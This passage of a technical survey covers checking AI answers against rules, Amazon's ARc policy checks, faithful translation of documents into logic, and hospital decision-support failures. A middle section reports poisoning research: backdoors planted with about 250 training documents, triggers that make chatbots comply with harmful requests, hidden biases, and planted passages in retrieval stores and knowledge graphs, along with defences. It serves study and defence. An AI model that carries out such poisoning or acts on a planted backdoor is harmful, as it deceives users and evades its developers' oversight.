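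Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one correct answer. If a wrong answer about a drug did five times as much harm as a correct one did good, Fable 5.2's score would fall from 67 to about 19. With the same weighting, a model with 60% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate would score 52, because it would answer only 1.6% of the questions wrongly.

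Models can also score well on a public test because they saw the questions in training. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, and in October it compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. The scores differed by only 0.2 points on average, which is good evidence that memorised questions did not distort the results overall.

A wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the fact, because the model might produce it if allowed to reason first. The model may also fail to repeat a correct answer when a nurse words the question differently. The test measures how a model answers one set of questions, and its average score can hide a dangerous gap, as a knowledge graph's average can.

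### Checking a readable copy

Some argue that developers don't need to verify the network itself. They can train a decision tree or a set of rules to imitate it, a method called distillation or rule extraction, and then check the tree or rules with the tools used for hand-written knowledge.

If the hospital then runs the rules and retires the network, the checkers' proofs apply to the system in use, although the rules may be less accurate. If it keeps running the network, the proofs apply only to the rules, which are a copy. In ACAS Xu, the network was the copy, and Reluplex found an input where it disagreed with the original table, so a proof about the table would not have covered the network.

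An exact copy is possible in principle. The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is equivalent to two rules:

- If *x* is 0 or more, then *y* is *x*.
- If *x* is less than 0, then *y* is −*x*.

Every ReLU network has an exact translation of this kind, with at most one rule for each on/off pattern of its ReLUs. The translation of a network with 300 ReLUs could have up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ rules, too many for anyone to read. A set of rules small enough to read usually matches the network only approximately.

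An approximate copy can still support a proof about the network if someone also proves how far its output can be from the network's. Suppose the copy's steering command to an aircraft never exceeds 8 degrees, and the network's command is always within half a degree of the copy's. Then the network's command never exceeds 8.5 degrees.

The 2026 competition included problems of this kind, based on a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The designers had approximated the network with simple linear formulas, each for its own region, and asked whether the network stayed within a stated margin of them. Ladner and colleagues report that nine tools settled all 60 problems. The margin held in 59 and failed in one, and in that region a result about the formula does not automatically apply to the network. The verified network also included a second network that generated the camera images,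 so the 59 proofs concern artificial views of the taxiway.

Proving that a copy matches the network is no easier in general than verifying the network directly, because the tool has to reason about both at once. In 2017, Katz and colleagues tried a similar comparison between two copies of one network and succeeded only on small networks. The competition's new file format can describe properties that involve several networks, which should make such comparisons easier to set up.

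When developers compare rules with a language model, it is hard to decide which inputs to cover because the input can be any text. They can test whether the rules and the model agree on thousands of questions, but that shows only that the two seldom disagree on questions of that kind. If a language model writes the rules from a document and the rules then run without the model, reviewers can avoid this problem by comparing the rules with the document instead.

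## Benchmark tests of rules that language models extract from documents

A language model can write rules from a document, and an SMT solver can then apply them. Nobody has to trust the model's reasoning, but the rules may not match the document's meaning. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, or ARc, work this way. Since August 2025, companies have been able to use the service to check a chatbot's answers against their written policies on, for example, refunds or parental leave.

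### From a refund policy to a verdict

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how ARc works and try it on Ryanair's refund policy. A language model splits the document into passages and translates each one into variables and rules. Every variable has a type, such as true-or-false or a number, and a description in English. Two of the Ryanair rules involve these facts:

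- *o*: the flight operated
- *t*: the passenger travelled
- *d*: the airline denied the passenger boarding
- *r*: the passenger is eligible for a refund

Writing → for "if … then", the rules are

1. (o ∧ ¬t) → ¬r
2. d → r

A customer explains that the flight operated but the airline denied them boarding, and asks if they can have a refund. The chatbot answers yes. A language model translates this exchange into premises, o ∧ ¬t ∧ d, and a conclusion, *r*. The solver then returns the first of these verdicts that fits:

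| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules |
| Invalid | The rules and premises imply that the conclusion is false |
| Valid | The rules and premises imply that the conclusion is true |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false |

The order of the checks matters because a contradiction implies every statement, so without the first check the solver could label any answer valid. Here Rule 1 implies that no refund is due and Rule 2 implies that one is, so the verdict is "Impossible", and ARc displays both rules.

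The chatbot's answer was right, but the rules were wrong because the model had translated the broad refusal at the start of Ryanair's document without the exceptions listed later. If a reviewer changes Rule 1 to (o ∧ ¬t ∧ ¬d) → ¬r, it no longer applies to this customer. Rule 2 still gives *r*, so the verdict becomes "Valid".

ARc has several ways to find such mistakes before customers do. One tool checks for contradictory rules and unused variables, much like the anomaly checkers for hand-written rules. Reviewers can read the rules in plain English, which is produced by a template to avoid errors from a language model. They can also write test questions with expected verdicts, or judge scenarios that the solver generates from the rules. Reading all the rules from a long document is a lot of work, as one 274-page document produced 1,467 of them.

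ARc must also translate each new answer while the customer waits. Three language models do this separately, and the solver checks whether their translations agree in meaning. By default, ARc gives a verdict only if all three agree.

The solver is most useful when rules interact. In another of An and colleagues' examples, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park. Admission with the 40% senior discount comes to $35.75 after fees and tax, so a chatbot answers that the senior doesn't have enough money. Two Claude models from 2025 approved that answer. It is wrong because the park also sells credits at 60 cents per dollar of admission. Using credits reduces the discount to 25%, which raises admission before tax to $38.125, but the senior can cover $15 of that with credits that cost $9. Paying the remaining $23.125 in cash brings the total to $35.34 with 10% tax. ARc found this combination and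 did not approve the answer.

### What "99% soundness" counts

An and colleagues report that ARc exceeds 99% soundness, but they define soundness statistically rather than logically:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all answers checked)

They tested it on ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents whose answers often depend on conditions. They kept 377 correct answers and made most of the 186 incorrect ones by altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition or reversing a yes or no. Nobody corrected the extracted rules first. They ran each of the 563 examples three times, which gave 1,689 decisions:

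| | ARc approved | ARc did not approve |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 169 | 962 |
| Incorrect answer | 10 | 548 |

Soundness is therefore 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. A system that approved no answers would have 100% soundness, so An and colleagues also report the share of correct answers approved. ARc failed to approve 962 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 85%.

They chose this definition because companies wanted to know how likely a request is to get a wrong approval. But a customer looking at an approved answer wants to know how likely that answer is to be wrong. In this test, 10 of the 179 approved answers were wrong, or about one in 18.

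Soundness also depends on how many wrong answers the chatbot gives. A third of the test decisions involved wrong answers, and ARc approved 1.8% of those. If every answer had been wrong and ARc had approved them at the same rate, soundness would have been 98.2%, below the developers' target of 99%. There were only ten wrong approvals, and because each example ran three times, they could have come from as few as four examples.

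An and colleagues ran other methods on the same examples:

| Method | Soundness | Correct answers approved | Approved answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| ARc, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| One language-model judge, with extended thinking | 97.1% | 55.0% | 7.3% |
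| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several sampled answers | 93.0% | 86.3% | 10.8% |
| LINC, an earlier mix of language model and logic prover | 99.9% | 6.6% | 1.3% |

LINC could not process 696 of the 1,689 cases. ARc approved far fewer wrong answers than the single judge (10 against 49), but also far fewer correct ones. Of ARc's approvals, 5.6% were wrong, compared with 7.3% of the single judge's, a difference that could be due to chance.

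ARc's developers do not regard a refusal as a failure, because the chatbot can revise its answer using the solver's feedback. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. Repeated attempts also give a wrong answer more chances to be approved. Of the 14 ConditionalQA questions that the documents do not answer, ARc had approved an answer to one after up to ten revisions, while the panel of three judges had approved answers to nine.

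Several hours of correcting the rules by hand also helped. On 62 test cases about the Ryanair policy, the corrections raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and reduced the number of wrong answers approved from two to zero. But only 18 of the cases had wrong answers, and by the formula for clean test runs, approving none of 18 is consistent with a true rate of wrong approvals of up to 15%. The reviewers had also already used some of the cases while correcting the rules.

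### "Provable assurance" and the fake doctor's note

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses and "provable assurance" in detecting hallucinations. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99% figure, but AWS doesn't define it in either notice. In An and colleagues' test, the strict version of ARc had an accuracy, in the usual sense of the share of correct decisions, of 42.4%, while approving every answer would have scored 67%.

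"Provable" is accurate for only one step. When ARc returns "Valid", the solver has shown that the conclusion follows from the rules and the premises. Solvers have bugs, but ARc also returns the relevant rules, so another prover can repeat the check. There is no proof that the rules match the document, or that the premises and conclusion match the chatbot's answer. Those two translations have only measured error rates, and all ten wrong approvals could have happened even with a perfect solver.

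The AWS documentation page *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. Let *n* mean that the student has a doctor's note and *l* that the student may submit late. If the school's policy has been translated into the rule n → l, the claim becomes the premise *n* and the conclusion *l*, without the word "fake", because no variable represents it. The solver can then correctly return "Valid".

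Comparing three translations does not reveal a missing variable, since all three models have to use the same variables. Scenarios that the solver generates do not reveal one either, because they contain only existing variables. The table used to check ONCOCIN's chemotherapy rules also missed conditions that no rule mentioned.

Suppose a reviewer adds a variable *g*, meaning that the note is genuine, and changes the rule to (n ∧ g) → l. The premises become n ∧ ¬g, and the verdict changes to "Satisfiable", because the rule doesn't cover fake notes. To get "Invalid", the reviewer must also add a rule that a school would probably consider too obvious to write down: students may submit late only with a genuine note, l → (n ∧ g).

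### How faithful the translations are

Contracts also leave a lot unwritten. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied non-disclosure agreements using an existing dataset that labels whether a statement follows from a contract, contradicts it, or does neither. One contract allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. Strictly, it does not follow that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, although it seems to. The agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure. When the researchers relabelled examples by strict logic, 71 changed from "follows" to "neither".

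Five language models then translated the contracts into formulas for Z3. Verdicts from Claude Sonnet 4.6's translations were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 48%. Some translations added assumptions with no basis in the text. For a clause about returning materials on request, one model invented rules about permissions and about obligations that outlast the contract.

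Wang and colleagues also asked the models to give the solver's verdict themselves. The models often reported that a statement followed from the contract or contradicted it when the solver, once run, found neither. This happened in 15.3% of cases for the best model and 52.5% for the worst, although the higher figure includes cases where the model's code did not run. ARc avoids this problem because it runs the solver itself.

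Tax forms are much easier to translate, because they give ordinary taxpayers explicit instructions for each box. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had language models turn US tax forms into Lean programs with one function for each box. They corrected the programs using one set of tax returns and tested them on returns that accountants had written separately. OpenAI's GPT-6 got 95% of the returns for 2025 right on its first translation and 100% after corrections. When it calculated the returns without writing a program, it got 38% right, or 66% with web search.

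A program with a perfect score on these returns can still contain errors, because the returns exercised only about 73% of its branches. Han and colleagues also sampled 50 boxes from a program by Claude Opus 5.5 and compared each one with a reference program for all possible inputs. An AI agent proved that 43 were equivalent and found inputs for which the other seven differed. Opus was wrong in six of those cases, and in the seventh the reference program mistakenly gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000.

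### Which checks catch the errors

Most documents have no reference program to compare with. One substitute is a round trip, in which a model translates a sentence into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tested roundtrip verification on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. At first, 45% to 67% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the area of law. After a model diagnosed and repaired the failures, 79% to 95% passed.

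Passing the check is only moderate evidence that a translation is faithful. Suppose a policy grants a refund if the flight is five hours late and the passenger did not travel, and the first translation drops the second condition. The English version made from that formula mentions only the delay, so the second formula matches the first and the check passes. Failing the check is weak evidence of an unfaithful translation, since the mistake may have occurred in the translation back into English. One of the researchers judged 25 translations without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were fully faithful, as were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four had only minor errors.

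Planting errors in correct translations gives a clearer measure of how well a check detects them. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) changed one thing in each translation, such as removing a "not" or reversing an implication. On one set of simple sentences, a round trip with a small language model caught only 22% of these errors. The same model caught 98% when asked directly whether the formula matched the sentence, but only half on longer sentences. Larger models might do better with both methods.

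Clark and Katz's own method checks the translation with a hand-built English grammar and a solver instead of a language model. The grammar derives the possible meanings of a sentence, and the solver checks whether the formula matches one of them. "Every student read a book", for example, can mean that they all read the same book or that each read one. The method made no mistakes on the planted errors, but it cannot judge sentences it cannot analyse, and a single unverified sentence blocks the whole problem. On one benchmark, it therefore answered only about a quarter of the questions, all correctly. That benchmark's sentences were also far simpler than those in a contract, and each benchmark needed its own settings for turning the grammar's output into formulas.

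Even with a trusted reference, an equivalence check in mathematics can accept the wrong formula, because any two proved theorems are both true and therefore logically equivalent. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq* that a stronger prover therefore lets more unrelated pairs pass. This is less of a problem for rules in a refund policy, because they are not theorems that a prover can prove separately.

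Human reviewers need help to read formal rules accurately. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked people to review changes to policies that control access to cloud systems. On the hardest part of the task, they were right 39% of the time, compared with 93% when they had a tool that summarised which requests each policy allowed.

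Some disagreements come from ambiguity in the document itself. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) reports that translating the same medical-device requirement several times exposed ambiguities. Ryanair's policy, similarly, offers a possible refund when departure is at least five hours late but doesn't make clear whether this includes passengers who took the delayed flight. Both readings produce consistent rules, and either could pass a round-trip translation check, so someone at the airline has to choose between them.

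## Poisoning experiments on training data and document stores

An attacker can make an AI system give wrong answers without touching its engine, by corrupting what the system learns from or looks up. Researchers call this poisoning. Suppose someone wants a hospital's chatbot to tell people that amoxicillin is safe for patients with a penicillin allergy. They could plant that claim in three places:

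- on web pages that a language model's developer will collect as training data
- in a store of documents that the model searches before it answers
- in a knowledge graph that outsiders can edit, or that software builds from text they can edit

### How many documents it takes

In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model that is an enormous amount of text, so large models seemed hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The group, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents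 were meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. The intended behaviour here was harmless, with the model writing gibberish.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. Collecting more data therefore gives an attacker more places to plant documents without increasing the number needed.

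Making a model produce gibberish is an easy goal for an attack, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also did not test complex behaviour, such as an AI agent taking harmful actions in certain situations. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small for a current model.

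The researchers also tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which a trigger makes a finished chatbot comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the dataset, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. But in that test the attacker could write directly to the small, curated dataset used for fine-tuning (additional training of an existing model). That is much harder for an outsider than posting on the web.

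### From a web comment to a model

A planted document has no effect if the developer never collects it or filters it out. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on a public web page would reach the training data. They worked with saved copies of pages, so they did not post anything on real sites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for language and quality. The overall chance is

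0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%. To get 250 documents through, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

That figure combines two experiments that are not fully comparable. Souly and colleagues used long documents full of gibberish, while these comments were ordinary questions and answers of about 37 words. Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

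To measure the effect of such comments, they trained models on text that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. When one token in 100,000 was poisoned, their largest model, which had only 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured brand in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Training to follow instructions removed most of this effect, leaving 53.6% against 51.3%. The effect shrank more in larger models than in smaller ones.

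### False medical claims

AHRQ's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US health agency's summary of a study in *Nature Medicine*, describes a simulated attack with more serious content, in which researchers put false medical information into a popular training dataset. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital where members of the team work, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medically harmful answers.

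The standard open-source benchmarks for medical language models did not detect the poisoned models. A benchmark can reveal a planted falsehood only if a question touches on it, and even then a few wrong answers barely change the average score.

The researchers had more success comparing the models' answers with a biomedical knowledge graph. In a simulation, this caught 91.9% of the harmful content, a figure that does not measure false alarms. The method works only if the graph does not contain the same falsehoods. NYU Langone reports no test against an attacker who tries to evade it.

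### Filtering the data and auditing the model

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested four kinds of filter for removing poisoned data before training, using 100 poisoned and 5,040 clean mathematics examples. Most versions of the filters found none of the poisoned examples, and the best found fewer than half.

Those filters had no information about the attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave the defenders much more help. The researchers created training sets of short, ordinary answers, such as "59°" for a temperature conversion, that carried a hidden bias towards a target such as Ronald Reagan. After training on this data, GPT-4.1 chose Reagan 80% of the time when asked to name its favourites, even with a random tenth of the examples removed. Models trained on clean data almost never chose the target.

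One defence used a language model that was told exactly how the attack worked to remove suspicious examples. It caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples, and GPT-4.1 still chose Reagan 64% of the time. Having another model rephrase every answer reduced this only to 60%. None of the eleven defences applied to the data consistently stopped the attack, although some of the same filters caught every poisoned example in several older attacks. The experiment tested an attacker who adapts to defences, because the researchers had already discarded any example that a similar filter flagged.

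Auditing the model after training worked better, but only for the simplest version of the attack. When auditors asked the poisoned model directly about its preferences, a second model judged that something was wrong in 100% of the tests, but it also did so in 30% of the tests of a clean model. Direct questioning did substantially worse when the bias appeared only after a trigger, which an auditor would not normally know.

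The attack also required more access than an attacker gets by posting comments on the web. In most tests, every training example was poisoned. Success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. For example, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues' finding about a constant number of documents therefore does not hold for every kind of poisoning.

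Another approach is to track provenance, meaning where each piece of data came from, which avoids having to recognise the poison itself. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, but they did not test this. A digital signature can show who issued a document and that nobody has changed it since, so it would expose an altered drug guideline or a model file modified to run malicious code. But a signed document can still be false, and none of these experiments measured how much protection signatures provide.

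### Planting documents where a model searches

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system searches a document store for the passages most relevant to a question, then gives them to the language model along with the question. An attacker can poison the store without influencing training, and the attack takes effect as soon as a search returns a planted passage.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced an attack that planted five texts for each targeted question in a store of millions and produced the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. Five texts are a tiny part of the store, but they can be most of what the model reads. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only if the retrieved passages include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer.

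Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, repeated the attack on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, two standard question sets. The system gave five passages to Llama-3-8B, a small open model. With one planted text per question, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 responses on HotpotQA and 64 on Natural Questions. With five planted texts per question, it appeared in 96 and 92. For a model nearly nine times larger, the HotpotQA counts were only slightly lower, at 57 and 95.

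These counts include responses that mention the false answer only to reject it. A language model that judged the same responses found that, with one planted text, Llama endorsed the false answer 35 times on HotpotQA and 42 times on Natural Questions. One planted text is therefore dangerous, but less so than the usual measure suggests. The attacker also has to know in advance which questions to target.

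### A vote with a guarantee

One defence makes it possible to prove that a few planted passages cannot change the answer. The model answers from each retrieved passage separately, and the system returns the majority answer. Suppose a nurse asks whether a patient with a penicillin allergy can take amoxicillin, and the system retrieves ten passages. The model answers "no" from seven, "yes" from one, and "the passage does not say" from two, so the system answers "no".

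Each planted passage takes the place of one genuine passage, so it can change only one vote. The worst case is that it replaces a "no" with a "yes":

| Planted passages | "No" | "Yes" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | No |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Tie |

In general, if *c* passages give the correct answer and *w* give the most common wrong one, the correct answer still wins against *m* planted passages when

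c − m > w + m

or m < (c − w)/2. Here (7 − 1)/2 is 3, so the answer is safe against two planted passages. This holds whatever the passages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works.

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to free-text answers, where "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" should count as the same vote. One of their methods counts the keywords that the separate answers share. On the RealtimeQA question set, their system answered 71% of questions correctly when not under attack, about the same as an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would remain correct under attack. The system may also withstand attacks on other questions, but this isn't guaranteed.

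Their main tests allowed one planted passage out of ten, which is a far weaker attack than filling most of the search results. *PRA-RAG* (2026), a newer method with a provable bound, similarly uses one planted text among eight in its default test.

Voting also works poorly when the answer depends on combining passages. If one passage states that amoxicillin is a penicillin and another that allergic patients must avoid penicillins, neither passage alone answers the nurse's question. Dahal and Xiong's results fit this explanation. Their adapted version of the keyword method reduced the number of responses containing the false answer from 64 to 42 on Natural Questions, but left it at 60 on HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from several documents.

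### Defences without a guarantee

Dahal and Xiong compared the keyword method with two other defences. One was an added instruction telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. The other, adapted from a system called TrustRAG, filters out suspicious passages and then resolves conflicts between the rest and what the model already knows. These are the results for 100 Natural Questions with one planted text each:

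| Defence | Responses containing the false answer | Responses endorsing it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 42 |
| Instruction to be cautious | 70 | 55 |
| Keyword vote | 42 | 20 |
| TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |

The instruction appeared to make matters worse. TrustRAG looks slightly worse than the keyword vote in the first column but much better in the second, because its responses often mention the false answer in order to question it. A language model judged the responses for the second column, and when it gave a definite verdict, people agreed with it in 64 of 69 cases. TrustRAG may also have made ordinary answers less useful. On 200 HotpotQA questions without any poison, the judge could not determine whether 147 of its answers were correct.

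Detectors that look for unusual patterns in the search scores worked only against small attacks. On HotpotQA, two of them caught 59 of the 60 false answers when there was one planted passage per question, but none of the 96 when there were five. A planted passage is easy to spot when its score stands out from the others, but not when most of the results are planted.

Dahal and Xiong used the same attack texts against every defence, so their results do not show how each defence would perform against texts rewritten to get past it. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this for rerankers, models that many systems use to sort search results more carefully before passing on the best ones. Adding a reranker reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG from 72.6% to between 32% and 35%, even though the reranker had not been trained on attacks. Yang and colleagues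 then designed an attack against rerankers and report that it works well even with a single planted document. The full version requires a copy of the reranker, but a simpler version requires only the ability to add documents.

Assumptions about the attacker differ widely between studies. *RAGuard* (2026), which describes another filtering defence, assumes that attackers can write to the store but cannot alter the model, the users' questions or the prompt. In its tests, poisoned texts made up 5% to 30% of the store, a far larger share than five texts among millions. The paper does not cover attackers who bury the correct document under irrelevant ones.

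### Poisoned knowledge graphs

If anyone can edit a knowledge graph, an attacker can add the false fact that amoxicillin is a macrolide. That fact can corrupt every conclusion that depends on it and, like the same error in the drug rules, can pass a consistency check. Random sampling is also unlikely to catch planted facts. If five of a million facts are planted, a sample of 300 has about a 0.15% chance of including any of them.

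There is less direct evidence about this kind of attack than about attacks on document stores. *RAG Safety* (2025) notes that most earlier experiments with planted facts studied software that predicts missing links in a graph, rather than language models that consult a graph. Much of the recent work concerns graphs that software builds from documents, where the attacker changes the text instead of the graph. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025), changing less than 0.05% of the text reduced the accuracy of a system's answers from 95% to 50%.

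*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *KEPo* (2026) both found that such graphs resist attacks designed for ordinary document stores. But the graphs are still vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. Liang and colleagues designed an attack on relations that several questions share, so that one false relation could corrupt many answers, and it succeeded up to 98% of the time.

### Corrupting rules that people write

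Outsiders usually cannot edit hand-written rules, so the equivalent threat is an insider or someone who influences the people who write them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* describes such a case. Practice Fusion sold patient-records software that also showed doctors medical alerts. In 2020 the company admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid manufacturer. It had asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and the manufacturer's marketing department helped design the alert.

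The civil settlement also covered thirteen similar arrangements with drug companies. The government alleged that companies helped choose the guidelines behind the alerts, set the criteria for displaying them and sometimes wrote their text. The settlement involved no finding of liability.

Technical checks would probably not have prevented this. An engine can apply a corrupt rule correctly, the rule may not conflict with any others, and a signature would only have confirmed that the rule came from Practice Fusion. The agreement that resolved the criminal case required an independent organisation to review and approve every sponsored alert before the company used it.

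One case proves that this can happen but doesn't show how often. The experiments that planted faults in rule bases are little help either, because those faults imitated honest mistakes. Someone who deliberately writes a false rule can make it look plausible and run the anomaly checkers on it before adding it.

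## Hospital records of failures in rules and learned models

Hospitals use clinical decision support software to warn doctors about dangerous orders, remind them of overdue tests and flag patients who may be getting worse. Some of this software applies rules that experts wrote, and some runs models trained on patient records. Vendors and hospitals check both kinds before release, so the failures hospitals find later are ones those checks missed.

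### One product in 358 hospitals

Most American hospitals buy their drug rules from a vendor. One such product, Medi-Span, includes rules on interactions, allergies and doses. Each hospital connects the product to its own patient-record system and decides which alerts to display. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the product's protection remains after this setup.

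The scores come from a test run by the Leapfrog Group, an American patient-safety organisation. Staff enter 10 to 14 invented patients into the hospital's live system and place unsafe orders for them. The score is the share of those orders that trigger a correct warning. Medi-Span scored 94% with every alert switched on, before any hospital had configured it. The 358 hospitals that used Medi-Span averaged 61.1% in 2017, 65.7% in 2018 and 68.8% in 2019.

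| Type of unsafe order | Product as designed | Hospital average, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Duplicates another treatment | 100% | 75% |
| Interacts with another drug | 100% | 78% |
| Daily dose wrong | 100% | 80.4% |
| Single dose wrong | 100% | 80.6% |
| Patient is allergic | 100% | 96.6% |
| Wrong route, such as an injection into the spine | 50% | 95.3% |
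| Potentially fatal | 100% | 81.2% |

Hospitals were missing most of the alerts about age and diagnosis. A patient's age is almost always on record, so missing data is unlikely to explain the lack of age alerts, and many hospitals had probably switched them off. Diagnosis alerts also depend on staff keeping records current. For example, many hospitals struggle to record pregnancies accurately, and a rule about drugs that harm a fetus never applies if the pregnancy isn't recorded.

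Hospitals did better than the vendor's product only on routes of administration. The vendor had left out some unlikely cases, which it is now adding. Many hospitals prevent such errors by removing the dangerous route from the ordering menu.

The comparison makes the product look better than it should, because the score ignores needless alerts. Doctors would soon learn to ignore warnings if a hospital displayed every one, so part of the gap reflects deliberate choices. But missing 19% of potentially fatal orders is hard to justify as a way to reduce interruptions. Two of the five researchers also work for Medi-Span's maker, though the differences between hospitals don't depend on the product's own score. In 2018, hospitals' scores ranged from 24% to 100%, and the choice of record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation. In a 2024 test of one group of 16 hospitals that shared a record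 system and a drug product, scores still ranged from 26% to 89%.

### A changed code and two years of missing alerts

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, often causes thyroid problems. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston therefore had a rule that suggested a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced how it failed:

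1. In November 2009, the record system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the rule, which still tested for code 40.
2. Patients already taking the drug kept code 40 in their records, so their alerts continued.
3. New patients had code 7099. The rule would not have applied to them for a year anyway, so at first nothing visible changed.
4. From late 2010, new patients who needed a test triggered no alert. The total fell slowly as earlier patients stopped taking the drug.
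5. In February 2013, one of the researchers was demonstrating the system and happened to choose this alert as an example. It failed to appear for several test patients. Staff corrected the rule the next day.

The researchers estimated from the normal trend that 9,774 alerts were missing. The engine had worked correctly throughout, and the rule had been right when it was written. The rule would also have passed a consistency check, but a simpler check that every drug code in a rule is still in current use would probably have caught the fault immediately.

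The team then plotted the daily counts of all 201 active alerts and investigated three more malfunctions:

| Alert | What went wrong | Estimated effect | First sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions about sex and smoking but left their values blank, so the rule could never apply | 176,708 missing alerts in 850 days | The plot, after the alert had already resumed |
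| Reminders of all kinds | A software upgrade that was only meant to tidy the code | 859,182 extra alerts in a few days | Immediate complaints from users |
| Aspirin or similar drugs for heart disease | A separate drug-classification service lost its list after a server restarted | 69,592 extra alerts in 19 days | Almost immediate complaints from users |

During the upgrade fault, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy showed a recommendation for a mammogram. Doctors notice that kind of error, but they have little reason to notice an alert that fails to appear. After the plot showed the gap in lead tests, the investigators had to restore old backup tapes to find the edit that caused it. The official change log did not mention the edit, and a bug had corrupted the automatic log. The investigators never learned who made the edit or why, and the same flaws in the logs would have hidden a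 malicious edit.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 doctors in charge of hospital information systems, and 27 had experienced at least one malfunction. Of these, 24 had learned of malfunctions from user reports, but only 9 from routine testing. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The survey shows that the problem extends well beyond Boston, but it does not measure how common the problem is, because the respondents had answered an invitation on a mailing list.

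### Eye drops, nasal sprays and lists that update themselves

A rule can also fail even when nobody has changed its text or the codes it uses. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine failures that involved how a patient takes a drug.

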